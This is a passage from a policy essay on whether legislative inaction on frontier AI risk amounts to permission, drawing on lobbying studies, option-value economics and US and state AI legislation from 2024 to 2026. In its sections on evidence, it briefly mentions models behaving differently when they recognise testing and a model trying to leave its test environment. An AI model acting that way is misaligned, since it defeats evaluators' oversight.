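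Businesses had much more money than their critics. Trade associations spent an average of about $1.3 million on lobbying, compared with less than $200,000 for citizens' groups. But the two sides rarely faced each other without allies. Companies recruited consumer groups and charities, officials joined both sides, and a strong campaign tended to provoke a strong response. When Baumgartner and colleagues added up the resources of everyone on each side, they found a large imbalance on only 19 issues.

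On those 19 issues, money seems to have helped more in defending existing policy than in changing it. Defenders had the large advantage on seven issues and kept the policy unchanged on six of them. Challengers had it on twelve and won some change on five, or 42%, almost the same as the 41% of all 98 issues on which policy changed. Nineteen issues are too few to support much, but defenders also benefited modestly in a statistical model of the whole sample. With other factors constant, moving from a poor position relative to opponents (the 20th percentile) to a good one (the 80th) raised defenders' estimated chance of complete success after two years from 76% to 94%. The effect was weaker after four years.

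The president's position mattered more. The estimated chance of policy change within two years fell from 24% to 6% when the administration actively defended existing policy. The executive order of June 2026 expressly withheld authority for mandatory licensing of frontier models, and White House opposition could keep a licensing bill from passing even if no company lobbied against it.

The study's use here is limited because its sample included only issues on which at least one organisation was already lobbying. The method therefore could not detect a grievance that powerful interests had kept from becoming an issue at all. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledged that many issues never come up, and that existing policy may already favour the wealthy because of earlier battles. According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, they also argue that the concerns of the poor are missing from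 the congressional agenda.

Second, the researchers recorded outcomes, but money can also affect how hard a politician tries, which a roll call does not show. One lobbyist complained that an ally in Congress had voted the right way but had not pressed his colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist believed the ally would not lead the fight because he wanted to raise money from business, especially the high-tech industry.

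The data are also old. They predate super PACs, which emerged in 2010 and may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the findings still hold.

Even so, policy did not change within two years on 69% of the issues in the study's sample, regardless of which side had more money. Bills normally stall in Washington, so a stalled bill such as Grassley's on whistleblowers is weak evidence that legislators accept the risk and equally weak evidence that companies bought their inaction.

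### Spending on AI policy

AI developers have sharply increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, including on energy and government contracts, so they do not show how much was spent opposing or supporting safety rules.

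Election funding followed on a larger scale. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes what it considers excessive regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are initial sums, not what either side had spent by the November midterms.

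None of these figures shows an effect on legislation. Donors often give to likely winners and to politicians who already agree with them, so a group can back many winners without changing the result of any election. A group can also influence policy in ways that election results would not reveal. Much as people in Gary may have anticipated U.S. Steel's objections, a legislator may drop a bill because she fears a campaign against her next year, even if the group has spent nothing in her district.

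### Lobbying and legislators' judgment

Concluding from the companies' lobbying that the legislature never made a democratic judgment requires showing that the lobbying caused the inaction, and that it did so in a way that bypassed legislators' own assessment of the risk. Some critics draw this conclusion without showing either.

A defender of the deference argument can say that lobbying is a lawful part of making that assessment. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and companies often know things about a proposal that legislators need to hear. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists mostly work with officials who already share their goals, and that about 40% of the advocates in their study were government officials. A senator who uses a company's talking points against an AI bill may have opposed it before hearing from the company.

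The companies may also have persuaded undecided legislators. Bachrach and Baratz offer a way to separate this from pressure. They call a relationship power when one person complies for fear of a penalty, authority when he complies because the request is reasonable by his own values, and manipulation when he complies without realising that anyone has asked something of him.

Suppose three senators each fail to act on the same bill. A lobbyist has convinced the first that the risk is small. The second still thinks the risk is serious but is afraid of a super PAC. The third never hears about the bill, because a lobbyist has persuaded the committee chair not to schedule it. Only the first has judged the risk acceptable. Their silence looks the same in all three cases, so anyone who says that the bill's opponents won the argument needs evidence that legislators were convinced, and that the argument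 was about the danger rather than how the bill was drafted.

Supporters of regulation lobby as well. The 22 groups that wrote to the Senate committee in support of Grassley's bill were trying to influence the agenda, and Anthropic's donation shows that some industry money is spent in favour of safeguards. This makes it harder to say that Congress hears only one side. But even evenly matched sides do not have an equal chance of getting the result they want, because if neither can win a vote, the law stays as it is, which is what opponents of a new law wanted.

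Developers have also asked for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they want only silence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. But a request for rules in general does not commit a company to any particular bill. The company may believe that the danger is real, prefer one national standard to many state laws, or expect that compliance will burden smaller rivals more. Its executives may also spend their own money in ways that conflict with the company's request, as Brockman's support for Leading the Future illustrates. To find out whether a developer helped cause the silence, one has to look at which bills it supported and which amendments it asked for.

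A developer that has told Congress the present law is inadequate cannot easily claim, in a dispute with an employee, that the same law represents Congress's settled view of what is safe enough.

### What would prove the claim

To show that lobbying caused the silence on a particular risk, a critic would need evidence that the legislature would probably have acted without the lobbying. Written commitments from a majority of members would help, as in the invented case of the sixty supporters. So would testimony or documents showing that a committee chair had planned to schedule the bill but decided not to after contact with a company, for reasons unrelated to the bill's merits. A comparison like Crenson's could add support if otherwise similar legislatures acted where the industry had applied less pressure. The critic would also have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as opposition from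 the White House or a dispute over how far federal law should displace state law.

Neither the spending figures nor the general research on lobbying meets that standard for frontier AI. The claim that developers' lobbying caused Congress's silence is plausible but unproven. It is more plausible for particular bills than for AI policy as a whole. A lobbyist can stop a bill by persuading one committee chair, but keeping all of AI policy off the agenda would have required far more control than anyone appears to have had.

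Anyone who says that legislators decided to accept the risk has to support that historical claim, so a critic can answer it without proving that a company blocked the bill. Such proof would add an objection based on fairness, because the company would be relying on a permission it had obtained by preventing a decision. But that objection applies only to the companies responsible. An illegality requirement also covers the employees of a rival that did not lobby or that lobbied for the bill, so a critic who wants to replace the requirement for everyone needs a reason that does not depend on one company's conduct.

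## Silence because lawmakers are uncertain

Legislators who have the time and the votes to regulate frontier AI may still hold back because they don't know how dangerous the models are, or whether a given rule would help. Some never reach a view. Others deliberately wait for better evidence, which is a decision about when to act.

### Not knowing enough and choosing to wait

Suppose a committee member cannot tell whether a company's test results are alarming, so she never forms an opinion on a bill that would restrict releases. A colleague reads the same results, concludes that the evidence will be much better in a year, and votes to postpone the bill. He has decided to wait, but like the members who set up a commission in the earlier example, he has not judged the releases acceptable.

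A defender of the deference argument can reply that the colleague has accepted the chance of harm during that year. This is true, but he has accepted it only for the year, and only because he expects to learn something by the end of it. If he expected to learn nothing, he would have no reason to wait.

A decision to wait and a failure to decide look alike from the outside, because neither produces a statute. A decision to wait is easier to recognise if legislators set a date for returning to the question and assign someone to study it. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) cites two statutes that put a waiting period into law as precedents for a temporary moratorium on new AI rules. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.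 A 2004 statute kept federal regulators from burdening the new commercial human spaceflight industry, and that restraint expires in 2028. Congress had to vote again to make the temporary tax ban permanent, so its original decision had not settled the matter. The dates also show that a waiting period can last for decades.

A legislator may also plead uncertainty, as some senators have done on AI, because it is a polite way to oppose a bill. Her wish for more evidence is more credible if she votes to fund a study or to make companies disclose what they know.

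### The case for waiting

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argued that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems if they develop, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to justify it. His main reason is that people learn by trial and error, and usually adapt to new technologies better than critics expect. He argued that if lawmakers regulate for hypothetical worst cases, they prevent this learning and the public loses products it would have valued. One of his examples is 23andMe, which the Food and Drug Administration ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic-testing kit.

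Early rules can also be hard to remove. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise their business around them, and the people who run the resulting compliance programmes gain an interest in keeping the statutes. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard because manufacturers did not want to make separate products for one large state. Flame-retardant chemicals spread into homes across the country before people understood the harm to health.

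Dickinson and Frazier see the same danger in AI bills that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Drafters meant these thresholds to catch a few of the largest models, but ordinary models may soon exceed them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it generates an answer, which a threshold based on training does not count. Lawmakers who had waited would have known this before choosing what to measure.

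Legislators can make an early rule easier to undo by adding a sunset clause, under which it expires on a set date unless they renew it. They can also delay enforcement until an agency has the staff to evaluate what companies submit. Dickinson and Frazier recommend both but doubt that politicians will adopt them, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Their doubt about politicians is reasonable, but if a legislature does pass a rule that it can easily undo, much of this argument for waiting no longer applies.

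Thierer accepts that precaution can make sense if the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and mentions government limits on possessing uranium and bazookas. The hypothetical cyberattack model might qualify because damage to a hospital would be tangible and could follow soon after the release. The probability of such damage depends on how well the attacks work and how easily users can defeat the safeguards. The company's evaluators know more about both than any legislator does, so lawmakers who adopt Thierer's approach may need the company's test results to find out whether his exception applies.

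### What option value favours

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a more exact account of why delay can be worthwhile. They considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when development could be done later but could not be reversed. If people will know more later about what the wilderness is worth, the chance to use that knowledge gives them an additional reason to leave it alone for now, even if they have no particular aversion to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

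Option value favours delaying whichever step would be harder to undo, so it is not a general argument against regulation. Legislators can repeal a statute, although this is hard once companies have organised themselves around it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can never recall them. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports delaying such a release more strongly than it supports delaying the rule.

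Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out this assumption and called it independent learning. Thierer assumes nearly the opposite, that people learn about a technology by using it. Both can be right about AI. A company cannot find out how millions of people will use a chatbot without releasing one, but its evaluators can discover before release that a model is able to plan cyberattacks. In both cases, the legislature will not learn the result just because time passes.

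### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than acting now. Passing a rule now costs 10 and prevents the harm. Lawmakers think there is a probability of 0.2 that the risk is real, in which case the harm would cost 100. If they wait and the risk is real, there is a probability h that the harm arrives before they learn the risk is real. Otherwise, they learn in time and pass the rule at a cost of 10.

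| If lawmakers wait | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not real | 0.8 | 0 |
| The risk is real and the harm arrives first | 0.2 × h | 100 |
| The risk is real and lawmakers learn in time | 0.2 × (1 − h) | 10 |

The average cost of waiting is 20h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 18h. Passing the rule now costs 10 in every case, so waiting is better only if h is below about 0.44. Waiting costs 3.8 on average if h is 0.1, and 20 if h is 1, meaning the harm always arrives first.

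If lawmakers had to choose once and for all, they should pass the rule, because it costs 10 and the expected harm without it is 20. Waiting is better only because they can still pass the rule later, and only if they are likely to learn of a real risk in time.

More generally, if the rule costs C, the harm costs D and the probability that the risk is real is p, waiting is better when

h < C(1 − p) / (p(D − C)).

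The result is very sensitive to the estimates of danger. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, h has to be below about 0.04 for waiting to be better. If the harm is 100 but the probability of a real risk is only 0.05, the expected harm is 5 and waiting is better whatever h is. Two legislators can therefore use the same method and disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate the size or likelihood of the harm differently.

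### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats the harm as a one-time loss of 100 from which society recovers. Some harms are irreversible, such as deaths or the spread of a dangerous model's weights. Lawmakers may then know exactly which rule they should have passed but be unable to undo the harm. Irreversibility makes the case against waiting stronger than a loss of 100 suggests, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then favors avoiding the harm.

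The calculation also assumes that rules work. Suppose a rule written before lawmakers understand the risk prevents the harm only half the time. Passing it now would cost 20 on average, with 10 for the rule and 10 for the harm it fails to prevent. Waiting to write a rule that works would cost less unless the harm is certain to arrive first. This strengthens Dickinson and Frazier's case.

Lawmakers who learn of a real risk may still fail to act on it. If they pass the later rule only half the time, the average loss from waiting is at least 11, even if the warning always comes early enough. Passing the rule now would then be better at every value of h. This is a serious problem for the case for having Congress wait, since policy stayed the same for two years on most issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying.

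Having a rule and not having one also burden different people. A developer bears much of the burden of a rule, whereas hospital patients may be harmed by the lack of one. Adding up these burdens can show which policy is less harmful overall, but not whether it is fair.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In the example, the rule costs 10 no matter when lawmakers pass it. The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, gives a reason to doubt this. Early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are evident, control has become expensive and slow.

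*Social Control of Technological Risks* says people know little about a new technology's effects early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to control later, because people come to depend on it. Technology Liberation Front (2018) compares late control to putting a genie back in its bottle.

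AI shows some signs of this. Bengio and colleagues write that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on the model. If this dependence raised the cost of a later rule in the example from 10 to 50, waiting would cost 10 + 10h on average. That is more than the cost of passing the rule now, unless the harm could never arrive first, in which case the two costs would be equal.

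Collingridge favoured decisions that can still be corrected if they prove wrong, and he did not conclude that governments should ban whatever they do not understand. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, discuss his work in connection with incrementalism, the practice of proceeding in small steps. For AI, this could mean a rule with a sunset clause, or a release to a limited group of users whose access the company can withdraw. Both keep more options open than a permanent ban or the publication of a model's weights.

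### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the February 2026 second edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report takes no position on which mistake is worse and recommends no policies.

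Evidence about frontier AI risk is slow to arrive, partly for scientific reasons. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Models have also become more likely to recognise that someone is testing them, and may then behave differently, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

Other evidence already exists, but developers keep much of it private, as the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained. Some of the developers' reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets. Developers may also be working with internal models that are more capable than any that outside researchers can study.

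This private knowledge also complicates Collingridge's picture of an early period of ignorance. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that a new technology's consequences may at first be known "only by those closely involved in development work". In that case, legislators could learn of the danger before the technology is widely used, while it is still easier to control, if someone at the company told them.

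### Why a legislature that waits should protect informants

If legislators are waiting for facts, they have a reason to protect the people who can supply them. Waiting makes sense only if legislators are likely to learn of a real danger before it causes harm. Some employees of frontier AI companies will know of such a danger first, and they are less likely to report it if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so.

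In the worked example, early reports would lower h. If h fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the average cost of waiting would drop from 9.2 to 5.6. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the cost would drop from 12.8 to 7.4, and waiting would become better than passing the rule now. Early warnings make waiting less dangerous, so whistleblower protections can appeal to people who do not want Congress to regulate AI yet. Bengio and colleagues include these protections among the measures governments have begun to use to generate evidence about AI, along with safety evaluations, disclosure requirements and incident reporting.

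This makes the deference argument harder to use in the cyberattack case. An employer cannot easily justify dismissing the employee on the grounds that legislators chose to wait for evidence, because she gave the government evidence. Whether protecting her would reduce the legislature's authority is a separate question.

Uncertainty can give legislators a reason to protect informants, but they may think other considerations outweigh it, and a judge could not read the protection into a law like California's on this ground. The strength of that reason also depends on what legislators are waiting to learn. If they want to see how other countries' rules affect investment, for example, an engineer's report about a model's abilities does not help them much.

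If no test can reliably detect a capability, a company's employees may know as little about it as legislators do, though they may still know that managers skipped a test or ignored an ambiguous result. A company might also respond to whistleblower protection by letting fewer employees see its evaluations, so fewer people could notice a problem. A legislature could discourage this by requiring the company to record its tests and share the results with its safety staff.

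### Reports that are wrong

Employees may supply false alarms instead of facts. Thierer describes how groups exaggerate the dangers of new technology for money or publicity, and how the resulting panics push lawmakers into far-reaching controls. He also warns that people frightened of imaginary dangers may overlook real ones. AI employees usually have less to gain from raising an alarm, since they risk their jobs and sometimes valuable shares. But honest employees can still be mistaken, and colleagues who share the same fears may make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

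To add false alarms to the worked example, let f be the probability that a mistaken report leads lawmakers to pass the rule when the risk is not real. The unnecessary rule costs 10, and there is no real risk in 80% of cases, so false alarms add 8f to the average cost of waiting. If protection lowered h from 0.4 to 0.2, it would save 3.6. False alarms would cancel this saving only if f reached 0.45, meaning that lawmakers passed the rule by mistake in nearly half of the cases with no real risk.

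The balance could be less favourable with other numbers. Each false report also takes up officials' time, and many of them could delay the discovery of a true one, which would raise h rather than lower it. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI employees raise false alarms, and the numbers here cannot replace that evidence.

The objection is a good reason to limit protection to reports that an agency can check, and to require a reasonable belief in a serious danger. Grassley's bill sets a limit of this kind by requiring the danger to be substantial and specific. An agency also needs people who can understand the reports. Dickinson and Frazier point out that compulsory audits only look like oversight if the government doesn't pay for the expertise to evaluate them, and the same is true of employees' warnings.

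When legislators distrust employees' warnings, the alternative source is often the company itself, which has a financial interest in finding its own model safe. Excluding the company's critics would therefore not leave legislators with neutral information.

### Audits and incident reports

A legislature might get better facts by ordering audits, in which qualified reviewers examine a company's models and practices. Auditors can ask every company the same questions, while employees' reports depend on someone noticing a problem and daring to report it. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that Congress could consider new transparency requirements, although he opposes what he calls a "regulate-first" approach. Someone can therefore favour letting companies experiment and still want them to disclose more.

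Audits are probably better for collecting routine information about every large developer. But auditors can miss a danger if the company limits their access or the model behaves differently during the audit. Bengio and colleagues caution that a risk is not shown to be low just because outside testers didn't find it. They also report limited evidence on how well current AI risk management practices, including audits, work. An employee can tell auditors what the company didn't show them, or that it released a different version from the one they tested.

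Incident reports also arrive too late to prevent a harm if companies have to report only after a model has caused it. A broader duty could cover near misses, such as a model that tries to leave its test environment and fails. The company would still have to recognise the event as reportable and be willing to report it. If it doesn't report the event, an employee may be the only person who can disclose that.

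If audits and incident reports worked well, employees' warnings would add less. Suppose audits and reports had already brought h down to 0.1 in the worked example. Protecting employees who give warnings would then save only 0.9 if it halved h again, and false alarms could cancel that saving much more easily. A legislature that has created such a system and paid for the experts to run it could reasonably use this argument to leave employees unprotected while it waits, but one that has ordered no audits could not.

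## What legislatures have done about frontier AI since 2024

Since 2024, at least four states have enacted laws about frontier AI developers, but Congress has enacted no comparable safety law. The state laws mostly cover what developers must publish, report or promise. They neither explicitly permit nor forbid a company to release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. Evidence of what lawmakers thought about such releases has to come from the bills they passed, dropped or failed to vote on, and from the reasons they gave.

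### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The ban would probably not have covered the hypothetical cyberattack model, because its evaluators expected damage in the tens of millions of dollars, but it would have covered a more dangerous one.

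The Senate passed the final bill 30 to 9, and the Assembly supported it by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to help develop rules based on evidence.

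SB 1047 is a case of a blocked majority on the scale of silence. A governor's veto deserves more respect than a committee chair's refusal to schedule a bill, because the state constitution gives the governor a part in making law and he answers to voters across the state. Legislators could also have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each chamber, but they did not try. The bill had enough votes for that in the Senate but not in the Assembly. A defender of the deference argument can therefore say that the lawful process produced a decision, but the decision was that this bill was the wrong instrument. Newsom objected partly that it covered too few models, which is hard to describe as accepting the danger.

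The following year looks more like postponement. The experts reported in June 2025, the legislature passed Wiener's SB 53 in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The experts' study and the lawmakers' return to the question are good evidence that the delay was a real decision to wait.

The legislature passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases one year, then enacted SB 53, a safety law without that ban, the next. Someone could reasonably call this a decision to leave releases to the companies. They could add that the Act stops cities and counties from making their own rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers, which suggests that legislators saw it as a fairly complete scheme.

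A simpler explanation for the missing ban is that the governor had just vetoed one, and a sponsor who wants some law rather than none leaves out what the governor will not sign. The Act also requires a state agency to recommend each year whether its definitions need updating, so legislators expected to return to the subject. The record shows that they settled for disclosure, but not whether most of them thought disclosure was enough.

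### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety law to replace them. Had the moratorium become law, AI companies could have cited its text to argue that Congress had chosen to leave their industry free of state regulation, an argument that oil companies made without such text in *Isla Petroleum* and lost.

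On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fell apart. Blackburn, who proposed the removal, was mainly worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children and musicians.

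The vote doesn't belong on the scale, because nobody was proposing to forbid or allow a release. But it counts against the claim that Congress has accepted the risks of frontier AI, because Congress had a chance to stop the states from interfering with developers who take those risks, and it declined.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. Whatever its legal force, the order is evidence of the president's policy but only weak evidence of what legislators accept.

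### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Their 2026 amendments removed the ban and made the Act similar to SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

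New York's vote is better evidence of a decision to allow dangerous releases than anything in California's record. California's ban never became law, so its legislators had nothing to repeal. New York's legislators voted to remove a ban from an act the governor had signed, so they had plainly considered the conduct. But they had also passed the ban a year earlier, and removing it was one of the governor's conditions for signing. A legislator who believed that dangerous releases were intolerable could have voted for the amendments because she expected the alternative to be no safety law at all.

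Illinois enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026. National Law Review's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* reports that a Connecticut act in force since 1 October 2026 protects employees of large frontier developers, and that California has added requirements for AI auditors. Legislators who protect these employees evidently don't assume that existing law already covers everything worth reporting.

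The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a fuller decision. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that releases a model in Europe after meeting these duties can say that lawmakers considered this kind of release and set conditions for it. In the United States, a developer can say something similar only about duties that a particular state has imposed.

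### The House package of 2026

The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena reports that its first title would displace state laws on how developers build AI models, and that this would last three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on how people use AI would remain in force, as would general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. According to Trahan's office, the displaced laws would include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

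The federal replacement would be the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

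If Congress enacted that power, its silence about a particular release would be stronger evidence of permission than it is now. A company could say that Congress had considered dangerous releases, given an official the power to stop them, and left the rest alone. Enacting only the preemption title would remove state rules without replacing them, which would come much closer to the deliberate permission that the deference argument depends on.

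Neither has happened. By 17 September, eleven bills containing most of the original draft had cleared committee, although Saxena's account doesn't make clear whether all of them went through the House Science Committee. None had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped would come in November. He said the pieces could be combined into one bill that would be ready for a floor vote in December.

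These bills are among those that a legislature considered but did not vote on. The FRONTIER Act was only eight weeks old in September, so we can infer little from its lack of progress. The House's departure is more informative. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reports that the House left in mid-September and cancelled nearly two weeks of votes because Republicans were eager to campaign. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

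Johnson also had a reason specific to AI: he had told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is a policy judgment by the person who largely controls the House's schedule. But he may have wanted lighter rules than the ones on offer, so the remark does not show that he considered the present level of risk acceptable.

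### Requests for unanimous consent

In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival, senators came under pressure to act before the election. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for testing AI systems. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. According to the page summary of Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators say "none of it moves" about three of the best-known bills.

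Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and they need floor time, which the majority leader controls. A senator who has neither can ask for unanimous consent, but a single objection leaves the bill where it was.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate on 16 September. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), relaying The Hill, reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered to set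 up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

Paul proposed postponing the question to learn more, and his offer of a committee makes that more credible than if he had only said he was uncertain. But the Senate never decided to postpone it, and it did not adopt his committee or set a date for returning to the bill. Another senator opposed waiting, and the other 98 did not have to take a position.

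*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that an objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts two AI safety bills that Republican senators kept from being fast-tracked that month.

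Party loyalty does not explain all of these objections. On 30 September, Cruz blocked fellow Republican Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had also been negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and wanted to move forward, but that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

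### Grassley's whistleblower bill

Grassley's attempt in late September to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act bears most directly on the deference argument, but the public account has few details. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name anyone who objected or give a reason. Senators can also stop a request before it reaches the floor by privately telling their leaders that they would object, so a failed attempt may leave little public record.

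One possible reason is that a senator thought employees should report only illegal conduct, which would be a version of the deference argument. But a senator could equally have objected to the bill's remedies, wanted the committee to amend it first, or held it back as leverage over something unrelated. Without knowing the reason, one cannot conclude that even one senator rejected the idea of protecting warnings about lawful dangers.

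The attempt also doesn't show how many senators supported the bill. The bill has sponsors from both parties, including Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to Senator Coons's office (2025). LegisLetter counted six cosponsors by June 2026, so with Grassley, seven of the 100 senators had sponsored it. Others may have been ready to vote for it, but nobody has published a count.

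A single objection therefore doesn't show whether a bill had 99 supporters or only one. Successful unanimous consent is also limited evidence of support. The DEFIANCE Act's passage by unanimous consent in January 2026 shows that no senator cared enough to stop it, but it doesn't show that all one hundred had examined the bill and agreed with it.

### A recorded vote for comparison

The Senate held a recorded vote on an AI-related bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, on 30 September. The bill addressed what data centres add to household energy bills, not dangerous models. It had passed the House by 417 to 3, but the motion to advance it in the Senate failed even though senators voted 57 to 43 in favour.

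Although the bill failed, the debate suggests that the Senate was not content for data centres to push up household bills. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that the bill would only have required state regulators to consider new standards, and that its opponents called this toothless and wanted a mandatory rule. The Associated Press adds that some Democrats knew a victory would help the Republican sponsor in a close election. Most of the 57 senators who voted to proceed and many of the 43 who did not apparently wanted to do something about costs. The bill failed because it needed 60 votes, senators disagreed about how strict it should be, and an election was approaching.

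For the AI safety bills there is no roll call to examine, so the range of possible explanations is wider still.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before that vote, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Earlier in the month he had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

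The accord is not legislation, and Congress had no part in it. It does reveal that the administration's policy is to trust companies to regulate themselves. The White House was already moving that way in May, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a federal testing centre early access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A defender might call this national policy, but premise 1 of the deference argument gives authority over risk to the legislature, and a president cannot exercise that authority for Congress by signing an agreement with the companies concerned.

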